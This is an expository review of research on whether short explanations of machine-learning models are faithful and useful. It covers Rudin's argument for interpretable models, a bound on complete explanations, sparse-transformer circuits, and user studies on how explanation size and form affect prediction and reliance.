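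For some images that a classifier correctly labelled as ships, "harbour" alone was enough to keep the label. For some images of deer, "forest" was enough. Readers can quickly learn from this that the classifier can rely on the background, which would be hard to learn from a list of pixels. However, the explanation can only contain concepts that the researchers put in the vocabulary. Anything else in the numbers representing the image stays there during the test, so "harbour is enough" means that harbour is enough together with whatever the vocabulary doesn't cover. Erasing one concept may also change the strength of others.

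### When a few factors are enough

A few factors are enough when a few inputs have most of the weight, as with the first lender, or when inputs overlap. If every applicant gave the same answer to all eight minor questions, the lender could make one of them worth 8 points and drop the other seven without changing any score. Real inputs often overlap to some degree, which helps explain why simple formulas have repeatedly done better than people expected.

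In his classic paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed evidence that even "improper" linear formulas predict numerical outcomes, such as students' later grades, better than experts' intuition does. A formula is improper if its weights are not fitted to the outcomes, for instance because they are all equal. This evidence supports simple weights more than it supports using few factors. Dawes's formulas work because somebody has already chosen sensible variables and knows whether a higher value of each one predicts a higher or lower outcome.

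*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) comes closer to showing that a few factors can be enough. It simulated people guessing which of two German cities is larger. A rule called Take The Best checks facts about the cities, such as whether one is the national capital, from most to least reliable, and decides by the first fact that separates the two. It was about as accurate as multiple regression, which uses all the facts. But as with Lipton's decision tree, only the individual decisions are short. The rule still needs the whole ordered list, because different facts separate different pairs of cities.

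Rudin describes models that exploit this difference. A lender might refuse a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". A refused applicant needs to see only one condition that applies to her, because any such condition is a complete and true reason for the refusal. An explanation of an approval would be much longer, because approval requires that none of the conditions hold.

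### Rudin's case for replacing opaque models

Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should use simple models instead of summarising opaque ones.

She writes that such summaries "must be wrong," because if one matched the model everywhere, there would be no need to keep the model. A summary that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so the reader can't tell whether to believe it in any particular case.

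A summary can also match a model's outputs while misdescribing how the model produces them. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula that included race to the scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a formula that uses race can reproduce scores from a model that doesn't. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. Fidelity as defined above would not reflect the difference, since L compares only outputs.

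As for the alternatives, Rudin denies that simple models must be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful variables. She gives a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

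The simple model predicts no arrest for anyone who doesn't meet its criteria. Like the small decision tree that Rudin and colleagues describe, it does about as well as COMPAS. Longer forms also leave more room for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin gives two other examples. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and she and her colleagues gained more from understanding the results and correcting the data than from changing algorithms. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants in a competition to build an opaque model of credit default and then explain it, but interpretable models did just as well as opaque ones.

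She also suggests why this might happen so often. With limited data, many different models are almost equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and reasons that a large set probably includes a simple model.

Rudin's evidence is good for the kind of data she describes, but parts of her argument are weaker than they sound. COMPAS is a poor example of a complex model, since she herself believes it is secret rather than complicated. Matching its accuracy with three rules shows that its 130 inputs were unnecessary, but not that three rules can match the best machine learning models. She does cite other studies in which standard machine learning predicted reoffending no better than interpretable models. The Rashomon argument is a hypothesis, as she says, and gives little reason to expect a simple model to do well on tasks where only a few complex ones do. For images, she recommends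 networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, such as the head of a blue jay. These are about as accurate as the networks they came from, but they are not small, and a person could not work through how they calculate the similarity between two heads.

Her point about the unreliable 10% also depends on nobody knowing where the errors are. The two-question summary of the first lender was wrong only about applicants who gave different answers to the two major questions, so a reader who knew this could safely use it for everyone else. In practice, few summaries come with a description of the cases they get wrong.

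Finally, many people who need an explanation can't replace the model. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted their method to work on any model, partly because many of the most accurate classifiers are not interpretable. A regulator or a refused applicant can't replace a model that someone else owns. Rudin proposes a rule against using opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Until there is such a rule, these people have to rely on a summary.

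### A proof that something must be lost

For the largest models, Suzuki and Wang prove that some loss is unavoidable. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, their inequality is:

average surprise + length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of the right answers

The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right output, so a good model has low surprise. The complexity of an answer is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it from the input.

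A good model of a complex environment cannot have an explanation that is both short and complete. If it did, a computer could recover the model's probabilities from the explanation. A good model gives the right answer a high probability, and outputs with a high probability need only short codes, so the computer could store the right answer in a short code. The explanation and the code together would make a short program for the right answer, but no such program exists when the environment is complex.

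The result depends on a strict definition of faithfulness. An explanation is completely faithful only if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every output to any precision. A model's code and weights qualify, but a language model with 7 billion weights, small by 2026 standards, takes up 28 billion bits even when compressed. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading without stopping would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the model would take about seven years. The inequality holds even for a complete account of how a model responds to one input.

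The source of the answers' complexity also matters. If the right answer to every question were a long series of fair coin flips, its complexity would be high, but so would the surprise of even a perfect model, and "each flip is fifty-fifty" would be a short and complete explanation. So the inequality implies that explanations must be long only if the complexity of the answers is much greater than the model's surprise. Suzuki and Wang show that this can happen. They believe that language is complex enough for their result to matter, because computers wrote poor text before large models existed, but they say that nobody can realistically calculate the complexity of such an environment.

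The proof doesn't cover summaries that are only mostly faithful, so it isn't an argument against one with 95% fidelity. Suzuki and Wang leave such summaries to future work and conclude that designers should give up on complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

### Language models with few connections

Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the model itself easier to analyze. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between its units. In most language models, nearly every weight is nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models.

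They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average value. They call this part a circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When they disabled only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

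The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, another detects which kind of mark opened it, and a later part of the network copies that information to the place where the quotation ends. Another circuit detects whether a list contains other lists by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long text would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and their tests confirmed this for both the whole sparse model and ordinary models of similar ability.

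This reduction has high fidelity but a very narrow scope. Each circuit accounts for one small task, and Gao and colleagues chose the three they studied closely because those looked simple. Even so, each took about a day of a researcher's work. Some units had the same meaning across all the training data, but others did not. Making a model of a given size sparser also made it worse at predicting code. The researchers could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think models trained this way are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

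Even when a model has few connections, each one may not have a simple role. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had another language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where it applied undid at least three quarters of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most a quarter.

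In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the non-zero weights had a rule that passed by their strictest count. In a second pair of models with the same design, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. So forcing weights to zero made the remaining ones much easier to describe, but at least 85% of them still had no short description that passed. Even a rule that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes in those cases.

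## Do people predict a model better from a shorter explanation?

An incomplete summary may still be useful if it helps people predict what the model will do. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a formula with only two factors predicted the model best. But changing the length of other kinds of explanation has often left people's predictions about equally accurate, although extra parts slow readers down and readers dislike them. An explanation's content and structure seem to affect accuracy more than its length does.

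### Longer sets of rules

Narayanan and colleagues and Lage and colleagues, two largely overlapping teams from Harvard and Google, tested rule sets. Each line of a rule set gives some conditions and what follows from them. In one 2018 example, an alien is coughing on a weekend. One line defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", so the weekend counts as windy. Under another line, the alien wants fruit and grains on a windy weekend, so a meal of fruit and grains fits the rules.

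The rules were about aliens so that nobody could rely on what they already knew about food. Another version used symptoms and medicines instead of meals. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, and the rules were the whole model, so anyone who followed them correctly would always be right.

Narayanan and colleagues (2018) only asked people to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules. Lage and colleagues (2019) also tested simulation, where people had to work out a recommendation themselves, and asked whether changing one fact about the alien would make a good recommendation bad or a bad one good. The 2018 results cover 452 of 600 online participants, and the 2019 results cover 367 of 900. Most of the others had failed the practice questions.

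The rule sets had between two and ten lines. Both teams also varied how many terms each conclusion contained, how many new concepts like "windy" the rules introduced, and how often the same condition appeared. The table shows the average time each change added to a question. The two ends of each range come from the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the rule set | Extra seconds, 2018 | Extra seconds, 2019 |
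|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 to 1.7 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Naming new concepts instead of spelling them out | 11.8 to 15.3 | 7.9 to 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.1 to 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 |

At these rates, going from two lines to ten added nearly half a minute in 2018 but less than ten seconds in 2019. Some of the smaller effects could be due to chance. In 2019, repetition had no significant effect on time. The p-values in the regression table show a significant effect of extra lines only in the medicine version, although the paper's text names the food version.

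Accuracy changed much less than the time people took. Narayanan and colleagues found that people made slightly more mistakes with longer rule sets, but the increase was statistically significant only in the medicine version. In that version, people made fewer mistakes when the rules introduced more new concepts, perhaps because the harder problems made them concentrate. Lage and colleagues found that none of their changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy.

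People did find the longer rule sets harder to use. On Lage and colleagues' five-point difficulty scale, the average rating rose by about 0.4 points when the rules went from two lines to ten, and by 0.7 to 1 point when they went from one new concept to five. Ratings mostly rose with the time people took. As the researchers point out, people who finish online tasks faster earn more per hour, so participants may simply have disliked whatever slowed them down.

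These results fit the idea that readers can look for the line they need and ignore the rest. However, the researchers told people to put accuracy ahead of speed. In earlier trials with time limits or instructions to answer quickly, Lage and colleagues saw much lower accuracy. So a long rule set that only slowed these participants might lead a busy reader to make mistakes.

### New concepts

People were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a repeated group of conditions every time than when the rules gave the group a name, such as "windy" for "checking the news or coughing". Both teams had expected the names to help, since a name is shorter and a reader only has to learn it once.

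Lage and colleagues call these named groups "cognitive chunks", but they were not chunks in Miller's sense, because nobody had learned them yet. A reader who sees "windy" has to find the definition, check it against the alien, and then go back to the line while remembering the result. The word's everyday meaning doesn't tell the reader whether it applies to a coughing alien. Lage and colleagues suggest that people may have been faster without names because they could find the answer in one long line instead of two lines. They also wonder whether more familiar concepts would have worked better, but did not test this.

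Combining inputs into new factors can shorten an explanation, but the shorter version may take longer to use, at least until readers know the new factors well.

Simulation was also the easiest of the three tasks in the 2019 experiments. Questions about the effect of a change took 9 to 21 seconds longer, and people got more of them wrong. So someone who can predict a model's output in a given case may still have trouble saying what would change it.

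### Eight concepts or thirty-two

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations with more factors. The researchers used a neural network that sorts photographs by type of place, and explained its predictions with weights for the objects in each picture. In one explanation, a bed adds 4.2 to the "bedroom" score, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, and 35 other objects have smaller weights.

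The 125 participants saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or saw example images instead. Those with concepts marked which of the listed objects were in the photograph. A computer added up the weights and displayed a score for each of four types of place. Participants then chose the place they thought the network had predicted.

| Explanation | Objects recognised | Correct predictions | Median time per photograph |
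|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

People missed a larger share of the objects when the list was longer, but this did not make their predictions noticeably worse, possibly because a longer list spreads the weight over more objects, so each mistake matters less. People who saw example images predicted almost as well and took less time. Individual scores varied so widely that the gap of less than five points between example images and eight concepts could easily be due to chance.

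However, in the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the place with the highest score, given the objects a person had marked, as that person's prediction. They also used only photographs where marking every object correctly would give the network's answer. So the experiment mainly measures how well people spot objects in photographs. It provides little evidence about whether anyone can combine 32 factors in their head, because a computer combined them.

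Ramaswamy and colleagues describe 32 concepts as an upper bound for useful explanations. Their prediction results don't support this number, since accuracy was about the same with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody made predictions with more than 32. The bound is based largely on participants' stated preferences. After seeing how often explanations of various sizes matched the network, 28% of participants preferred 8 concepts, 33% preferred 16, 21% preferred 32 and only 6% preferred 64. These preferences could also support a limit of 16.

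Even so, existing explanations of this kind may well be too long. Some of the methods that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined use several hundred concepts, and one uses 660. Each extra concept in the experiment took people a little over a second, so at that rate, checking all 660 for a single photograph would take more than ten minutes.

### Which concepts the explanation names

A short list can also name the wrong concepts. To find the weights, researchers run the network on a separate collection of photographs in which people have labelled the objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same network using two such collections and often got very different concepts. For hockey arenas, the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with one collection, but plaything and road with the other. For cornfields, "dog" was among the top five concepts with only one collection,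 where dogs appeared in 12% of the photographs, compared with 0.5% in the other.

They found the same problem when they labelled individual units inside the network. Of 123 units, about half received very different labels from the two collections (60 according to the main paper, 69 according to the appendix). One unit was labelled a pool table detector using one collection and a horse detector using the other.

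The explanation "plaything and road" has only two factors and is easy to remember, but it would probably do little to help someone predict what the network will do with an ordinary photograph of an ice rink. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such explanations apply only to photographs like those used to produce them, and they recommend producing them from photographs that resemble the ones the network learned from.

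They also doubt that the network uses all of these concepts. When they trained simple classifiers to recognise the objects, many objects were harder to learn than the places they were supposed to explain. For example, one method explained "bathroom" using toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. A network seems unlikely to learn to detect these objects first and then use them to recognise bathrooms.

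### Simple algorithms that people could not predict

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that simplicity is neither necessary nor sufficient for prediction. Most people could predict whether a language model will classify a post as political, for instance, without knowing anything about its billions of weights. According to their theory, people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is:

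- **Available:** the concept behind it comes easily to mind.
- **Compact:** its behaviour fits together as a single concept.
- **Aligned:** the person and the algorithm apply that concept in the same way, for example by agreeing on which posts are toxic.

An algorithm can be compact even if it has many inputs. Likes, views and retweets count as one concept if people already think of them together as "engagement". This is close to Miller's idea of a chunk, which also depends on what the person knows.

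To test the theory, Popowski and colleagues recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned about 50 to each of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Participants saw a feed that their algorithm had ranked, but no explanation of the ranking. They practised with feedback and then guessed which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, so random guessing would be right half the time.

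People correctly predicted the five algorithms that met all three conditions 85% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the other twenty. They predicted even the hardest of the five more accurately (79.6%) than the easiest of the others (61.6%). One of the five used a large language model to rate how well each post was written. By contrast, people did little better than chance with an algorithm that just counted words like "I" and "my", and with one that measured what share of a post's punctuation was commas.

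Compactness alone was therefore not enough. The pronoun and comma algorithms were compact, but few people would think of them. In the statistical analysis, only the combination of all three conditions had a significant effect.

This result is about working out a rule from examples, not reading an explanation. Popowski and colleagues say the pronoun algorithm is compact and aligned "once you realize what the algorithm is doing". Participants who described their algorithm completely correctly got 97.5% of their predictions right, so the hard part was finding the rule. A one-line explanation such as "it counts first-person pronouns" might have solved the problem, but the experiment did not include one.

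Without an explanation, people came up with short ones of their own. About half of the participants described their algorithm using a single feature, as did about half of those whose descriptions were wrong. Among people whose algorithm ignored likes, views and similar counts, 44% thought it used them. People with completely wrong descriptions predicted correctly only 55% of the time, and the number of features they named made little difference.

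A few people did well for the wrong reasons. One participant was right 87% of the time by putting shorter posts first, although her algorithm used likes, retweets and views. Length happened to correlate with the real ranking in this set of posts, and she might do badly on a set where it doesn't. So a high simulation score doesn't prove that a person knows how a model works.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the theory. The "aligned" condition nearly assumes the result, because someone who applies the right concept just as the algorithm does will almost by definition predict it correctly. Five of the algorithms that failed this condition did so because the researchers had added random noise, which nobody could have predicted. The researchers also decided themselves which algorithms met each condition. They acknowledge that there is no obvious number of features at which an algorithm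 stops being compact, so a designer cannot use the theory to decide how many factors to include.

### Rules, weights and memory

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) varied both the size and form of explanations. Their neural networks classified wines or mushrooms from six measurements. Some participants saw a decision tree, two or three questions deep, that approximated the network. Others saw a list of three or six weights, and the rest saw a mixture of the two forms. Each of the 340 participants predicted the network's answer in 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. The explanations matched the network in 90% of the cases.

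The size of the explanation had no significant effect, though with fewer than 30 people for each combination of size, form and dataset, the experiment could have missed a small one. Form did make a difference, but whether a tree or a list of weights worked better depended on the dataset. When people could see the explanation for mushrooms, they were right 78.7% of the time with a tree and 65.6% with weights. For wine, people working from memory were right 72.3% of the time with weights and 63.9% with a tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think trees suited the mushrooms partly because the effects of the measurements there were less linear, and a list of weights cannot capture such effects well. The tree for mushrooms was also slightly smaller.

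When people had to use a tree from memory, their accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine and from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms. Hiding the weights made no significant difference.

To account for these results, Bin Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of a person who studies an explanation and then uses it. It stores the explanation in memory as many small facts. A weight is one fact, such as how much alcohol counts. A tree takes several facts for each question: which measurement it uses, the cut-off, and where each answer leads. Every fact has an activation, which determines whether the simulated person can recall it:

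activation = ln(sum of 1/√*t*) − mismatches + random noise

Here *t* is the number of seconds since the person used the fact, and the sum includes every time they used it. Facts used often or recently are therefore easier to recall. The mismatches are the number of details in which the fact differs from the one the person is looking for. The person recalls the fact with the highest activation, or nothing if no fact's activation is above a certain minimum.

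Suppose the first question in a tree is whether a wine's alcohol is above 11, and a later question is whether it is above 9.8. A person trying to recall the later cut-off has used it only once, 100 seconds ago. Ignoring the noise, its activation is ln(1/√100), or about −2.3. They used the first cut-off 4, 16 and 100 seconds ago, so its activation is ln(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.1), or about −0.2. The first cut-off loses 1 because it belongs to a different question, but the result, −1.2, is still higher than −2.3. The person will therefore probably recall 11 and apply it to the wrong question. If the minimum activation for recall is −1, they will recall neither number.

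Oberauer's participants made a similar mistake when they recalled a word from the right list but in the wrong place. A student in a preliminary study for CoXAM also made this kind of mistake, comparing a measurement with 0.56 before realising that the cut-off should have been 0.72.

Forgetting one step in a tree can do more damage than forgetting one weight. People can't get to the next question if they forget where an answer leads, but they can still use the other weights if they forget one. In CoXAM, people can also replace exact weights with a rough impression of which way each measurement pushes the model's answer and how strongly. They form this impression over many cases and correct it using feedback, so it depends less on recalling any particular number. This would explain why hiding the weights did so little harm.

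In CoXAM's simulations of people reading weights, rough impressions sometimes worked better than arithmetic. With the wine data, impressions gave the right answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 48.1% for approximate calculation. With the mushroom data, calculation did better, at 62.7% compared with 52.8%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference to larger numbers in the wine data, which make mental arithmetic harder.

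CoXAM's average accuracy in each condition was typically within about two percentage points of the participants'. But the researchers had adjusted three of its settings to fit each participant's answers, so the match shows that CoXAM can reproduce the pattern, which is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new people's answers would be. CoXAM's account of memory also suggests that deeper trees should be harder to recall, because a path through two questions requires seven facts and a path through three requires ten. The experiment, however, found no significant difference between the two depths.

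### Size, form or familiarity

The size of an explanation seems to affect accuracy less than it affects other outcomes, at least within the range tested. Most of the experiments let people see the explanation while they used it, and none gave them hundreds of factors. Both conditions made size less likely to cause errors.

It is harder to say whether form or familiarity matters more. Showing a tree instead of weights improved people's predictions for mushrooms by 13 percentage points, the largest effect of any change to a visible explanation in these studies. But the best form depends on how the model combines its factors. The evidence for familiarity is less direct. People were slow with newly invented concepts and failed to guess unexpected ones, but nobody compared familiar and unfamiliar factors in otherwise identical explanations.

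Size probably matters more when a person has to use every factor and give a precise answer. People using a rule set could ignore the lines that did not apply. Those given six weights only had to choose between two answers, so a rough impression was often enough. Guessing an apartment's price means adding up every term, which may be why two factors were easier than eight in that task.

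## Does a model with few visible factors lead to better decisions?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 participants to test how well people predict a model's output and how well they decide whether to follow it. They registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. People predicted the model best when they saw a formula with only two factors, but they were no better at estimating what apartments had sold for. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the model's weights were also less likely to correct a large error by the model.

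### Two factors or eight, visible or hidden

In the first experiment, 1,250 people in the United States estimated apartment prices online. Four groups had help from a linear formula with either two or eight factors and either visible or hidden weights. A fifth group had no formula. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, so people with the two-factor formula knew several facts that it didn't use.

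The researchers tested people on ten ordinary apartments for which both formulas gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. All four groups therefore saw the same prices, and only the presentation of the model differed. Participants had already practised on ten other apartments and learned the sale price of each. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's price, then saw it, then estimated the sale price. The table shows the averages.

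| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of their own estimate from the model's price | Error in estimating the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight factors, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two factors, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight factors, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
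| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People who saw two weights guessed the model's price about twice as accurately as people who saw eight, but they estimated the sale price no better than people who saw no weights. People who had any version of the model estimated sale prices much better than people who had none. The two-factor formula's error on these apartments averaged just under $180,000, so the average participant in every group would have done better by copying its estimates.

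Predicting the model's price may not have helped because people could already see the price when they made their own estimates. They then needed to know how far to trust it, and seeing the weights doesn't help much with that. In this experiment, people who saw two weights said they were slightly more confident in the model's prices than people who had an eight-factor model with a hidden formula, but they didn't follow those prices more closely.

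The group that saw eight weights did worst on all three measures. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this only after looking at the results, and the effect on people's final estimates was small, at most $16,000 when the average apartment sold for $1.2 million. The finding still gives some support to short formulas, since showing two weights seems better than showing eight, although hiding all eight worked as well as showing two.

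Participants might have struggled because New York prices were unfamiliar. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 750 new people and divided the prices by ten, which brought them close to typical American prices. The results were similar. People's guesses of the model's price were off by an average of $12,000 when they saw two weights and $26,000 when they saw eight. The average error in guessing the sale price varied only from $22,000 to $26,000 across the groups that had a model.

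### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The last two apartments in each test had unusual layouts. One was the invented apartment with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, all in 726 square feet. The two-factor formula was:

price = $1,000 × square feet + $350,000 × bathrooms − $260,000

For this apartment, that comes to $726,000 + $1,050,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000, so nearly half of the price comes from two extra bathrooms that few people in a one-bedroom apartment would want.

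The invented apartment has no sale price, but the other unusual apartment was real. It had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The formula priced it at $1.19 million, and it sold for $649,000. One of the practice apartments had the same size and number of bedrooms but only one bathroom. It sold for $849,000, close to the formula's price of $840,000.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain that the formulas go wrong because they leave out the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Neither formula includes the interaction between the two that makes this ratio matter. The eight-factor formula counts bedrooms, but only by adding a separate amount for them. Its price for the three-bathroom apartment also rounded to $1.5 million, so the extra factors did not fix the mistake.

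In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. They also made worse estimates for the real apartment with two bathrooms. People without a model came closer to that apartment's sale price than people with any model.

Showing people the model's weights made them miss errors, but there was no clear sign that this depended on how many weights there were. In the first experiment, the number of factors had no significant effect on how far people corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment. It had a significant effect in the second and third experiments, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues don't discuss which formula did better, and they describe the number of factors as having no strong effect on whether people corrected errors. So these experiments don't show that using few factors makes errors harder to notice,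 but they don't rule out some effect.

### Overload or anchoring?

The researchers had expected visible weights to help people notice errors, and they suggest two reasons why the opposite happened. One is information overload: the formula took up people's attention, so they were less likely to notice that a one-bedroom apartment had three bathrooms. They specify that they mean visual overload, which affects what people notice on a screen, and not the load on working memory.

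The other reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. While people estimated the sale price, their guess at the model's price was still on the screen. Those who could see the weights could work out that the model's price would be very high, and this guess may have raised their estimate of the sale price. People who couldn't see the weights guessed a lower model price, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. This explanation fits the people who saw two weights better than those who saw eight, because the latter were the worst at guessing the model's price for ordinary apartments.

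In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. They then saw the model's price next to their own estimate and could revise it. Participants who could see the weights corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment as much as those who could not. Both explanations predict this result, because participants had already looked closely at each apartment before the formula could distract them, and the guess on the screen was now their own estimate of the apartment's price instead of a guess about the model.

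Having a first estimate also let the researchers measure how much the model changed people's minds. A person whose final estimate is close to the model's price may have been close to it from the start. The researchers therefore calculated:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who moves their estimate from $1 million to $1.2 million after seeing the model's price of $1.4 million has moved halfway toward it and scores 0.5. The average score was 0.64 with two visible weights and 0.60 with eight hidden ones, not a significant difference. The score barely changed when the researchers told people that the prices came from a human expert instead of a model.

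However, visible weights did seem to have some effect when all four groups are compared. Both groups that saw the weights scored 0.64, while the groups that didn't scored 0.55 and 0.60, and the overall gap was significant. But in the first experiment, people who saw the weights strayed about $12,000 further from the model on ordinary apartments. So the evidence doesn't show that visible weights consistently make people follow a model more or less closely.

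The third experiment had removed the guess at the model's price and also made people study the apartments first, so it could not separate the two explanations. For the fourth, with 800 people, the researchers removed only the guess. Everyone had the two-factor formula, and half of them could see its weights. Half of each group also saw a message on unusual apartments warning that they might be outliers. The researchers added an even stranger apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. These were people's average estimates:

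| | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's price | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Weights visible, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Weights hidden, no warning | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Weights visible, warning | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Weights hidden, warning | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who could see the weights again corrected both prices by about $110,000 less. Anchoring on their own guess can't explain this, because they hadn't made one. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer significant for the smaller one, as one would expect if people had failed to notice the odd layout.

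"Overload" is a strong word for a display with two weights. If the explanation is right, even a very short formula can draw attention away from the case it is applied to, and making it shorter would not solve the problem. The warning may also have made everyone more suspicious of the model, whether or not they had already noticed the bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no data on how participants reasoned, so they can't tell whether people understood why the model was wrong.

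The warning also only partly fixed the problem. People who saw it still priced the larger apartment at $1.27 million on average, far above the $816,000 that the formula would give for the same apartment with one bathroom. They may have been anchoring on the model's price, which was on the screen in every version of the experiment.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Other researchers have found that explanations do help people catch errors under some conditions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the answer unchecked, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

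In five experiments, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these participants could catch the error by following the highlighted route instead of solving the maze.

The highlighted route made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, presumably because they were already easy to solve. The researchers expected it to help in 25-by-25 mazes but found no clear effect. In 50-by-50 mazes, it reduced over-reliance, and people also chose the correct exit more often.

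The next experiment replaced the highlighted line with written directions such as "left, left, up, right". These were harder to use, because people had to match each word to a step in the maze. Over-reliance was higher than with the line in both medium and large mazes, and no lower than with no explanation. The line and the directions described the same route in the same number of steps, so counting the parts of each explanation would not have shown which was more useful.

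The researchers then made the errors as obvious as they could by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. In another experiment, people over-relied less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. If one suggestion in five is wrong, checking earns a person at most an extra 10 cents per maze on average at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower rate.

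This account helps explain why seeing the weights helped people so little when they priced apartments. A blue line through a wall is direct evidence of a mistake, but the apartment formula can produce an absurd price even though every step of the arithmetic is correct. The weight on bathrooms is a clue, but people have to multiply it by three and then judge whether the result makes sense for such a small apartment. The outlier message was more like the blue line, since it showed people where to look. Participants also received a flat payment, so they earned nothing extra by checking.

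The effort of checking does not explain every result, however. If weights don't make checking easier, people who see them should do about as well as people who don't, as happened with the written directions in the mazes. But in three of the apartment experiments, people who saw the weights did worse, so an explanation may also make decisions worse if it distracts people from the case itself.

The maze results also tell us only a limited amount about explanations in general, because Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A real model's explanation often looks just as good when the answer is wrong.

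### Longer explanations from language models

Language models can add a fluent explanation to any answer, including a wrong one. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compare answers with more and less explanation, but most vary the content as well as the length, so they can't isolate the effect of length.

In one of them, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with the help of a language model that was sometimes wrong. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, people answered correctly only 17.2% of the time after reading an explanation, less often than without one. The model's responses had fewer than 180 words and required no specialist knowledge. Some participants distrusted one-sentence answers because they were so short, and one wrote that they "felt incomplete".

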